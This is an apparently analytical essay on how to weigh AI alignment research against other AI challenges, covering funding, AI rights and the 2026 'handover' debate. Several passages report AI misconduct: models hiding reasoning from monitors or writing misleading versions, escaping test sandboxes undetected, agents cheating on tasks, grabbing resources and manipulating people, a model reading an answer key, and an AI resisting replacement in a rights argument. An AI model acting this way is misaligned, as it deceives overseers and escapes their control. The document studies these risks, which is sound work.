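Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are the best-known pessimists. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which they wrote with four colleagues and posted on the forum LessWrong, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. It argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals of its own and very probably the wrong ones, and that an AI that capable with the wrong goals would kill us. It also argues that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still prevent this, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that development should stop.

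In the model, this means that *D* is very high and *k* stays close to zero as long as researchers use present methods. The benefit of stopping development doesn't depend on *k*, because people can't lose control of a system they haven't built. Stopping would also give researchers time to find better methods.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls a 2022 post, supposedly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. These are separate claims. If people aren't trying hard, *a* is low, and donors can do something about that. *k* is low only if people would still fail after trying hard.

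In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) worries about a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. He thinks human intelligence depends mostly on one fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that this algorithm is more powerful than today's language models. In the 2025 edition, he says nobody knows how the algorithm works, but he thinks someone will reverse-engineer it or invent something similar, and he expects this to lead to AGI and superintelligence.

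If he is right, most current alignment research may do little about the main danger, because it studies language models. His own approach is to learn how the brain produces compassion and respect for norms, and to apply that to AI. He made quick progress on the neuroscience in 2024, but his review of 2025 describes trying to apply it to alignment as slow and difficult. One researcher's slow year is weak evidence about *k*, but it doesn't suggest that his approach is easy.

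By contrast, *My research agenda and work*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the first AI able to take over will most likely be a language model with extra systems for continuous learning and managing its own tasks. The post tries to predict what new alignment problems those additions would cause, and accepts that something like Byrnes's AI could arrive first. Someone who gives Byrnes a one-in-three chance of being right should cut their estimate of *k* for research on language models by up to a third.

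MacAskill is more optimistic than any of these people. He puts the chance of survival at 80% in the example he calls close to his own views. With *S* at 0.8 and *k* at 0.3, 1% more effort raises *S* by 0.06%, twice as much as in the nearly solved case. But his 20% risk includes other catastrophes and leaves out some takeovers, so his estimate for takeover in the ordinary sense could be lower or higher than 20%.

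*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%. *The Problem* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, said he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, but that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%. With *k* at 0.3, moving from 10% to 50% changes the value of extra alignment research fivefold.

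Franzen, a technology journalist, worries less about AI killing everyone than about some people using AI to oppress and kill others. Someone who agrees would put *S* close to one and consider the concentration of power the larger problem. People who expect AI to be aligned largely by default can also argue that, if the problem is easy, customers and governments will probably push companies to solve it without help from donors. If takeover has a 3% chance, 1% more effort raises *S* by only 0.009%, even if *k* is 0.3.

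The company Mechanize has answered people who say its work will destroy the world. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* treats Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the nearest thing to a standard case for doom, and argues that the case can't be tested. Claims about systems that nobody has built are hard to test, but that is equally a problem for anyone who is confident that those systems will be safe.

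A low estimate of the risk can also reflect doubt that AI will be able to take over, rather than confidence that it won't try. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, separates whether superintelligent AI could disempower humanity from whether it would be motivated to. Many people doubt that AI will ever be so powerful, and he asks them what they would expect if they were wrong. Suppose you see a 20% chance that AI could take over, and a 50% chance that it would then choose to. The overall risk is 10%, which looks like the nearly solved case. But if AI never becomes that powerful, most of the other challenges shrink too, so alignment work and other work both lose value. In the worlds where most of the work matters, your *S* is 50%. A low risk of takeover therefore favours other work mainly when it comes from confidence that AI will be well motivated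 or that people will control it. Coups are a partial exception, since they may need less capable AI.

### How is alignment going in late 2026?

In December 2026, a team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), which reports its findings from testing new models before their release. The paper states that alignment is not solved. Developers therefore depend increasingly on monitors, often other language models, which read an AI agent's actions or written reasoning and block harmful steps. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* had drawn on 25 expert interviews to describe how such oversight might get worse. By December, many of the properties that monitors rely on were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

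*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any steps, while the best earlier model managed only problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't catch steps the model doesn't write down. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

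The researchers also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor saw only their actions. When Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it still refused in 64% of all its test runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

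These results show what models can do when told to. AISI gives no figures for how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use, and it still considers monitoring useful. In Carlsmith's terms, the tests are better evidence of whether AI could get out of control than of whether it would want to.

The year's incidents are better evidence about what AI systems do unprompted. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. In a similar incident involving Anthropic's AI during AISI's own testing, agents manipulated people. The OpenAI agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access. They evidently didn't need superhuman intelligence to do this, and they didn't take over anything. People who expected alignment by default should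 still lower their *S*, because developers had presumably tried to train their models not to behave this way.

Models could misbehave less often and still become more dangerous. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) suggests that they may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. If models misbehave half as often as before, but monitors miss three times as large a share of the misbehaviour, then undetected misbehaviour rises by half.

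Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said that many staff no longer think their companies can safely release their strongest models, and described models that hide their reasoning entirely or write a misleading version to satisfy the monitors. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

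Both groups of insiders apparently think *D* is high but disagree about *k*. Their doubts deserve some weight, because they have seen models that outsiders haven't. But worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones, so we can't infer from the article what share of staff agree.

### Does more research help?

All of this lowers *S*, but it is little evidence about *k*. To estimate *k*, we would need to know how much safer AI would have been if more people had worked on alignment. We can't tell this just from whether *S* has risen, because *D* may have changed too. The number of technical safety researchers roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, which should have improved the odds by 23% if *k* is 0.3. If *D* also rose by 23% because models became more capable, *S* would have stayed the same. Someone who looked only at *S* would wrongly conclude that the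 extra researchers had achieved nothing, when the risk would have grown without them.

A lack of success is also weak evidence that a problem is hard when little effort has gone into it. When the alignment field had about 300 researchers, some people argued that all its work would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so its failure to solve alignment was almost no evidence about whether a serious effort would succeed. That argument has become weaker as the field has grown, but AI companies still have far more people working on capabilities than on alignment.

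The clearest measured progress is on a related problem, stopping users from getting round a model's safety rules. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way of getting round those rules, rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. This is good evidence that deliberate effort can make AI safer in at least one respect. But the testers still got past the protections of every system they tested, and a model that resists manipulation by its users could have harmful aims of its own.

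How well AI can do alignment research matters even more, since only AI could increase the effort a thousandfold. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. This is only one model, and its successors may do better. But if they also underperform, AI will add more to the effort that raises *D* than to the effort that limits it.

The evidence is so thin that a *k* of 0.02 and a *k* of 0.3 are both believable, and the value of the next alignment researcher's work relative to other work differs fifteenfold between them. The disagreement about *S* matters less, because that relative value changes only ninefold between the nearly solved case and the hard but responsive case.

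### Plans for when alignment fails

Some work is useful only if AI takes over. Forethought's *Backup Plans & Cooperative AI* (2024) describes Finnveden's backup plans in detail. They are meant to make a misaligned AI less bad, though he would much prefer an aligned one.

He hopes for AI systems that don't take satisfaction in frustrating others, and that value each extra resource less the more they have, which would make them more willing to compromise. Even a little concern for people could help a lot. An AI that cared about the whole universe could leave us the solar system and give up only a negligible fraction of what it could reach.

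Developers who can't align an AI might still be able to influence some of its traits. Finnveden suggests that corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, could be an unnatural property that is very hard to train. Spite might be much easier to prevent. To find out which traits are easy to influence, researchers could vary the training data and see how this changes a model's behaviour in new situations. For instance, they could compare models trained only on zero-sum games with models also trained on games that reward cooperation.

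A trait has to last after people have lost control, but developers can't put a model in that situation to check whether it will. Ordinary fine-tuning may produce only a shallow fix for the cases they can test. As a last resort, developers could train several models in somewhat different ways and deploy the one that tests best. Finnveden calls this a hail-mary effort with a large chance of failure, partly because the models might detect what the tests are for and give deceptive answers.

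The value of such work depends on *S*. Suppose surviving futures have an *F* of 0.1, and a backup plan could make the future after a takeover worth 0.001 instead of nothing. In the hopeless case, the plan has a 90% chance of mattering and raises the expected value of the future by 9%. Doubling all alignment research would raise it by only about 1%. In the hard but responsive case, doubling alignment research would raise the expected value by 20%. When alignment is nearly solved, the backup plan adds only 0.1%.

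Pessimists about *k* should therefore favor backup plans much more than optimists do, provided that a plan could improve the outcome that much. The research could also help prevent failure, because the same experiments might reveal a way of training that reliably makes models corrigible. Finnveden thinks that being able to influence many traits makes the research about three times as exciting as it would be for corrigibility alone, not a hundred times. Hardly anyone has explored this direction, so a few researchers could learn quite soon whether it is promising.

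### Should researchers measure the difficulty first?

If so much depends on how hard alignment is, it may make sense to find that out before deciding how to divide research effort. One proposal measures difficulty as the time humanity would need to build AGI if it waited until it was more than 95% confident of safety, divided by the time it will actually take. A ratio of one means alignment takes no extra time. The proposer roughly guessed that leading AI companies behaved as if the ratio were between 1.1 and 1.5, and that many researchers at places like MIRI thought it was at least two.

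The proposer thinks finding out how hard alignment is could be much easier than solving it. Pessimists and optimists could turn their intuitions into predictions about existing models, and researchers could try to build the failures that pessimists expect, such as a model that pretends to share its trainers' aims. Clear evidence of such failures might also persuade companies and governments to stop, which a private belief that alignment is hopeless can't do.

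An invented example shows what such knowledge might be worth. Suppose a donor thinks the hard but responsive case and the hopeless case are equally likely. Alignment research would do 0.27 units of good in the first case and 0.018 in the second, or 0.144 on average, while another use of the money would do 0.10 in both. The donor should therefore choose alignment research. But a donor who first learned which case was true could choose the better option in either case and do 0.185 units on average. Finding out would be worthwhile even if it used up a fifth of the budget.

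This assumes that the research always gives the right answer. If it is wrong a quarter of the time, the average falls to about 0.154, and more than three quarters of the benefit disappears. If it is wrong more than a third of the time, the donor should ignore it and fund alignment.

In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that models now recognise so well when people may be watching that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would behave if they were free. Models will increasingly seem aligned even when they aren't. This is a serious problem for using tests to show that alignment is easy. It is less of a problem for showing that alignment is hard, because a model that misbehaves when it thinks someone is watching is unlikely to behave better alone.

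Osborne and Barez (2026) urgently call for better instruments in *Flying blind into the AI age*, and these might help. But even a perfect test of today's models would measure only how dangerous they are. To learn about *k*, researchers would also have to measure how much of the danger extra effort removes. They could give the same misbehaving model to teams of two, ten and fifty people, and have others test each team's repair in situations the team had never seen.

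## Do the two kinds of work help or hinder each other?

Effort on alignment can affect the other problems, and vice versa. A measure against AI takeover can make a human dictatorship more likely, and giving rights to AI systems could either prevent a takeover or make one easier. The calculations so far have mostly left out these effects.

### Should AI projects merge?

Companies that race each other have a reason to skimp on safety. One remedy is to merge the leading Western AI projects into one, which could stop to test or repair a model without a Western rival overtaking it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that this project would have far more power than any one company. No competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct, so insiders could more easily build secret loyalties into its models without being caught.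 The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems to others, and it would probably work more closely with the US government, leaving fewer independent centres of power.

The safety benefit is uncertain too. Pooling the West's computers could lengthen the American lead over China and leave more time for caution. But China might merge its own projects in response, and pausing a project founded to beat China could be politically hard. A single project would have fewer systems to protect from thieves, but thieves would have more reason to attack it. Governments might also be able to limit racing between separate companies through regulation.

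Forethought tentatively concluded that merging would probably do more harm than good, partly because its authors put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that merging cuts the risk of takeover by a fifth but raises the risk of a permanent dictatorship, if there is no takeover, from 5% to 9%. If the takeover risk without a merger is 10%, merging lowers the chance of avoiding both disasters from 85.5% to 83.7%, but if it is 50%, merging raises that chance from 47.5% to 54.6%. Merging improves the odds only when the takeover risk is above about 18%, so people who agree about a merger's effects can still disagree about whether to merge because they estimate that risk differently.

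In his interview with Wiblin, MacAskill said that many people who worry about existential risk favour concentrated power, because it seems safer if fewer groups are able to build a misaligned superintelligence or a terrible weapon. He disagrees, partly because people who win absolute power tend to be more like Stalin than like a randomly chosen citizen. He would prefer a coalition of democracies, since one democracy might well become authoritarian but several are unlikely to do so together. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours such a project over the alternatives, though it lists bureaucracy and concentrated power among the drawbacks.

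A good design could reduce the conflict. For example, a central project might be limited to pretraining and safety testing, and required to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. But a powerful project could abandon the sharing requirement much more easily than it could get rid of a real competitor. Whether to merge therefore depends heavily on how China would respond and on whether anyone can design checks that the project couldn't later ignore. Researchers can study both questions now.

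### Would rights make AI systems safer?

Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this gives a misaligned AI a reason to attack. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the AI will want to prevent this so that it can keep pursuing its own goals. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

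Salib and Goldstein doubt that a legal right not to be switched off would help, because the AI could not trust people to respect it for long. They propose the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which corporations already have. Trade would make both people and AIs richer and give both more to lose from a war. War also destroys resources. In their example, it destroys 20% of the total and each side has an even chance of winning, so each can expect an average of 40% of the original resources from fighting. Both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than that.

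Rights reduce the risk of conflict only while an AI gains from trade and can't win a war easily. If it is short of chips, it may pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, it may do better to take the energy that people need. An AI too weak to win a war could also use its earnings to become strong enough. Salib and Goldstein think rights are still much more likely to reduce the risk than to increase it. But in their model, conflict is practically certain without rights, at least for AI systems of moderate power. If developers can probably align or control such systems anyway, rights prevent less conflict, and the danger of giving AI more power matters more.

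In MacAskill's version, developers offer AI systems deals and train them to be risk-averse, so that they prefer a modest certain payment to a gamble on taking over. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars. If it values every dollar equally, a deal would have to offer at least $500 trillion to keep it peaceful. If it values money on the logarithmic scale from Moorhouse's example, and failure would leave it with one dollar, about $32 million would be enough. Developers would have to make the AI risk-averse first, which is an alignment problem too, though perhaps easier than giving the AI good aims.

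The AI would also have to believe the offer. Safety researchers often test models in invented situations, so the AI could reasonably suspect that the offer was another test. MacAskill suggests that companies could reserve a particular phrase and promise never to use it deceptively. They would then have to keep that promise even when a deceptive test would be useful.

Other people fear that rights would stop us from switching off dangerous systems. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, made this objection in an interview quoted in *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights*. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that switching an AI off need not destroy it, because someone can restart it later if its owner saves its weights and current state. The law already lets governments quarantine people or detain them before trial,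 and Alexander and Simon think American courts could allow an AI to be suspended on similar grounds, even if it were legally a person.

This is a good answer about shutdown, as long as the legal review can come after the suspension in an emergency. Retraining is harder to reconcile with rights. Reinforcement learning and restrictions on behaviour are among the main methods of alignment and control, but *AI Welfare Risks* argues that they could harm near-future AI systems, and accepts that this partly conflicts with safety. If an AI could refuse retraining, its developers might have no way to correct it and could only keep it suspended. Salib and Goldstein's package avoids some other conflicts by leaving out rights to privacy, self-improvement and reproduction. A right to privacy, for instance, could prevent researchers from finding out what an AI can do.

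### Work that helps with both

Treating models better may sometimes make them safer. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) study states in a model that resemble frustration or satisfaction and affect its behaviour, whether or not it feels anything. When they repeatedly rejected answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B, the model showed more signs of frustration and broke rules more often, and the rate at which it read an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Further training on the model's own narrated solutions reduced both the signs of frustration and the rule-breaking.

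The results are preliminary and come from one fairly old model. But they suggest that a safety test should sometimes begin with a series of failures, since a model that behaves well at first may behave badly after failing repeatedly. They are weaker evidence about welfare, because training might remove the signs of distress without removing any distress there is.

The overlap is clearer for secret loyalties, since auditors can look for them with the same methods they use for other hidden aims. Protecting model weights from theft also helps with both problems, and Forethought recommends both kinds of work whether or not projects merge. Better AI forecasts and advice could help a laboratory choose experiments and a ministry compare policies. Both could also use the extra time that slower AI development would provide.

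But some measures against concentrated power could make other risks worse. To stop the leading project from getting too far ahead, Forethought suggests outside oversight, cheap access to the project's near-best models, and a requirement to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power of its best one. Outside oversight should also help catch misaligned systems. Selling weights spreads power more widely, but also gives more groups a chance to lose control of a capable model or build weapons with it.

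### How obedient should an AI be?

Work on AI character has to deal with both AI takeover and human power grabs. MacAskill told Wiblin that a fully obedient AI is like a hammer, which its owner can use on a nail or on someone's head. The other extreme is an AI with its own goals that helps people only if it gets paid or feels like it. Fear of coups is a reason to make AI less obedient, so that it refuses a general's illegal order, but fear of takeover is a reason to keep it close to fully obedient, because an AI that acts on its own values is more dangerous if training has given it the wrong ones.

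MacAskill favours something in between, an AI with broad and uncontroversial concern for other people that doesn't promote a particular moral view. Refusals seem to me the safest place to start. An AI that refuses to help with a coup makes the coup harder without taking any power for itself, whereas one that tries to overthrow the plotters needs much more independence.

An excellent specification achieves nothing if the company fails to train a model that follows it. If the training works perfectly, the model will also follow the specification's mistakes. Progress on either problem therefore makes progress on the other more valuable, as with survival and flourishing. Few people work on specifications. MacAskill said in February 2026 that a handful of people inside AI companies decide how these systems use their discretion, and Google DeepMind reportedly had no team for this work.

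### The argument of November 2026

Even if developers could align superintelligent AI, people would still have to decide how much authority to give it. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. It also cited Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, and who thinks that in many other cases they should stay in charge even if they decide less well. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

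Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and elsewhere called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, who runs OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, had already criticised what he called a silent consensus in the industry that AI will sideline humans. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he thinks people share this view because a handover seems inevitable to them, not because they think it would be good.

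Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he distinguishes an AI that governs society, which he opposes, from one that completes a task such as designing a cancer drug. He wants AI to stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and he accused rival executives of adopting slogans about human control without changing what they build. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports a handover, based on his writing and what other Anthropic leaders have said.

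Some people openly defend a handover. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could be sure of that, and when most of humanity would have consented. Alignment research might answer the first question but not the second.

People who want humans to keep control need alignment too, since they can't govern through AI systems that don't follow their instructions. The researcher Boaz Barak hopes to use monitoring and keep aligned AI systems ahead of misaligned ones. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, points out that this would require limiting the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to do. Mowshowitz thinks the AI companies have no real alternative to handing control to AI, and that every other plan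 he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

Amodei's distinction makes sense for any single task, but millions of delegated tasks could add up to a gradual loss of human influence. Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

### Do they compete for people, money and attention?

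Specialists mostly can't switch between the two kinds of work. Salib is a law professor and Goldstein a philosopher, and neither would be an obvious choice to study the inside of a neural network. Ball came to OpenAI from AI policy, including a period at the White House. Ball (2026) writes in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that his small team asks how to restructure free society so that people keep their rights and agency. Hiring him for that probably took nothing away from alignment research.

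The two kinds of work compete much more for generalists who can work out what an unfamiliar problem requires. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes a research team he led before he left to work on Claude's character. The team studied timelines, takeoff speed, AI takeover and AI-enabled coups. Someone like him could do valuable work on either side, but time spent on one is unavailable for the other. The same is true of engineers who could run welfare experiments like those of Jhaveri and colleagues, and of the experienced managers every new institute needs.

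The two kinds of work compete directly for money while a donor's budget is fixed, because money is easier to move between them than people are. If giving grows as fast as some people project, they will compete less for money and more for people who can use it well.

Politicians have time for only a few laws on AI, but one law can serve several purposes. A law requiring developers to let outside inspectors examine powerful models would help against both misalignment and secret loyalties. Public anger might help such laws pass. Castro reports that 57% of Americans in one survey opposed a data centre in their community, and that more recent polling found broad support for greater oversight of AI.

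AI rights are harder to fit into the same campaign, because many people who want to restrain AI companies will not want to give those companies' products legal rights. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, records the view that advocates should pursue AI welfare through safety, since people rarely make sacrifices to grant rights unless they also benefit. This approach could win support for contract and property rights, though it offers little to an AI that can suffer but is too weak to threaten anyone.

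## What have funders, institutes and career advisers done since 2023?

Many of the organisations that advise and pay people in this field have changed course since 2023, and most now say that problems other than alignment matter. Such statements are easy to make, so grants and hiring are better evidence of their priorities. These suggest a large shift towards AI in general, but only a small one towards its non-alignment challenges.

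### Career advice

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but for years it also advised people on many other causes. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would put its active effort into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. It thought AGI might arrive by 2030, before governments had settled the laws and norms to govern it. It would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and it accepted that this would leave other causes more neglected.

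The decision did not favour alignment over other AI problems. Staff choose topics by how much the work would help AI go better, which leaves room for engineered pandemics and the grand challenges. Two months later, 80,000 Hours revised its ranking of problems. *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* explains that the organisation's main AI profile had mostly been about misaligned systems seeking power. The organisation added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list. Because so few people worked on them, it thought they might deserve even more consideration from newcomers than AI takeover. It removed some broad topics, including better decision-making in institutions, though it still considered them important.

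The 80,000 Hours problem list, as reprinted by Small Wars Journal (2026) in January 2026, put power-seeking AI, extreme power concentration and engineered pandemics in the top three places. They were followed by digital minds, the gradual loss of control to AI, AI tools for better decisions, space governance and catastrophic new weapons. Seven of these eight are problems other than alignment, and all eight ranked above great-power war, factory farming and climate change.

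The organisation distributes its own effort differently. It says a team its size can offer little more than one or two articles on many of the problems it lists. In 2025 it admitted that it had no well-developed career advice for some of the new ones, and it still tells most readers to keep power concentration in mind rather than work on it directly. Readers who accept the whole ranking will therefore find it much easier to use the website to find a job in alignment than one in space governance.

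80,000 Hours hired more staff after changing its strategy, and its *Half-year update* reports that it had reached 50. Since 2022 it has also restarted its headhunting service and launched a video programme. Open Philanthropy gave it $6.6 million for general support in October 2024 and $2.7 million for marketing in 2025.

The announcement drew objections on the EA Forum. A commenter called Rocky wanted the AGI work to have its own name and organisation, so that 80,000 Hours could keep advising people who cared about other causes. Over thirteen years, 80,000 Hours had built up trust and a place in search results that nobody could replace quickly. Rocky also argued that if transformative AI is only five years away, the world needs experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, whether or not they believe the forecasts.

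In its reply, 80,000 Hours said it had considered a separate website and might still create one. But it had to decide what to do with its existing staff and site, and the site didn't convey how urgent it thought AI was. Its older advice would stay online, and work on nuclear and biological risks was still relevant where it affected a world with advanced AI. It conceded that it might lose some of its traditional audience, and that this could even reduce its impact on AI.

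That last risk matters more for the small fields than for alignment, because the small fields need lawyers, diplomats and biologists. Many of these people would never visit a website about AGI but might have come across the subject while looking for advice on something else.

80,000 Hours edited its announcement in early 2026, changing "AGI by 2030" to "AGI within the next decade". It now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period a probability above 50%. It did not change the strategy. A few extra years make slow projects such as training treaty experts more attractive, so the new dates are a reason to develop advice on the entries lower on its list.

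### Institutes that moved, and one that closed

Forethought has the broadest agenda of any institute in the field. MacAskill and Moorhouse divide it into ten challenges, including AI takeover and "unknown unknowns". Forethought plans to have about 13 full-time-equivalent staff in 2026, little more than one per challenge.

Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy closed the Future of Humanity Institute, an older centre for such work, in April 2024. Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005, and both Ord and Cotton-Barratt worked there. Its researchers introduced the founders of 80,000 Hours to the argument that problems affecting future generations could be the largest of all. The faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising funds in 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining contracts. The two had been in dispute over administration for years, so the closure is poor evidence about how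 much anyone valued the research. It left the subject more dependent on charities that have to raise money from donors every year.

Some of the broader research began inside a funder, Open Philanthropy. The team that Carlsmith came to lead there began in 2019 with hypotheses that one early summary put as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". It later turned to subjects such as AI for better reasoning and deals with misaligned systems, and Carlsmith counts the report on AI-enabled coups among the results of its effort. Open Philanthropy has therefore probably supported some non-alignment work by paying its own staff, which wouldn't appear in a list of its grants.

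The Machine Intelligence Research Institute moved away from technical alignment without taking up the other problems. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its aim is still to prevent AI takeover, so counting every non-technical job as work on other problems would misclassify this change.

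Other groups kept working on alignment and grew. Geoffrey Irving leads Resolution, which received Coefficient's record grant of $160 million. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. If the risk is that high and research helps at all, spending heavily on alignment makes sense even to someone who takes the other problems seriously.

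### Where the grants went

Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is by far the largest funder. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its biosecurity funding, which is counted separately, grew from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million so far in 2026.

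AI has also become a larger part of the organisation's work. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports total giving of over $1 billion in 2025, and *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) says the organisation is on track for $2 billion in 2026. Given these totals, technical safety, security and field-building have grown from about a third of its giving to about half in one year.

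Coefficient does not say what share of this goes to problems other than alignment. Field-building can support both kinds of work, and Coefficient recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. But the largest grants it describes are mostly for technical research. The table lists them alongside some other public commitments.

| Recipient or programme | Commitment | Purpose |
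|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Alignment research |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million across two years | Research on alignment and control |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million to start | Bringing mathematicians into AI safety |
| Epoch AI | $68 million across three years | Data and forecasts about AI |
| Anthropic's labour-market programme | $200 million | AI's effects on jobs |
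| Call for work on middle powers | About $10 million | How countries other than the US and China can make AI safer |
| Multi-agent safety fund, June 2026 | $10 million | Dangers from AI systems interacting |
| Public round on power concentration | $4 million | AI-assisted seizures of power |
| Forethought's baseline budget for 2026 | $4.1 million | All the grand challenges |

These sums cover different periods and leave out private grants, so they don't give exact shares. But the first three rows total at least $240 million and the last four less than $30 million, and some of the smaller sum is also for preventing takeover. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, for example, calls for work on independent testing of AI and on checking that rivals keep their agreements, which would help against both misaligned systems and ambitious governments. Multi-agent safety is also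 mixed, because a group of AI systems can cause harm even if each does what its developer intended.

The row on jobs complicates the comparison, because job loss is also a non-alignment challenge. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing it. If that counts, spending on non-alignment challenges is close to the three alignment grants. If we count only power, digital minds and space, the problems this literature mostly covers, spending is still tiny. Donors evidently find it easier to fund problems that voters already worry about.

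Established fields are also easier to fund. When Open Philanthropy asked for proposals on technical safety in 2025, it could offer applicants a guide to 21 research directions, with about a hundred example projects and links to hundreds of papers. Nobody could yet write a guide like that for research on the gradual loss of human influence.

In the same interview, Berger said that Coefficient funds some work on American democracy but doesn't spend more because the area is less neglected than others. He is right about elections and courts in general, but preparing them for a coup carried out with AI is much more neglected, and a funder that decides by the broad category will miss that work.

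The other large funders are harder to assess. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and in October 2025 it promised $25 billion for health and "AI resilience". Berger says the resilience work overlaps with Coefficient's. But "resilience" could mean either defences against engineered diseases or tests for misaligned models, so we can infer little from it about how the foundation divides its money. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises donors privately, and outsiders can't calculate its split either. Manifund notes that Longview rarely considers grants below $200,000. At Forethought's cost per person, that would pay one researcher for seven or eight months, so a philosopher who wanted three months' funding to find out whether a question was worth pursuing would probably need another funder.

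Some grantmakers have considered the other problems and decided not to fund work on them. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* puts the existential risk from those problems in the low tens of percent, but treats catastrophe from unaligned superintelligence as nearly certain if developers build it with anything like present methods. Its author therefore funds only projects that might delay or prevent unaligned superintelligence.

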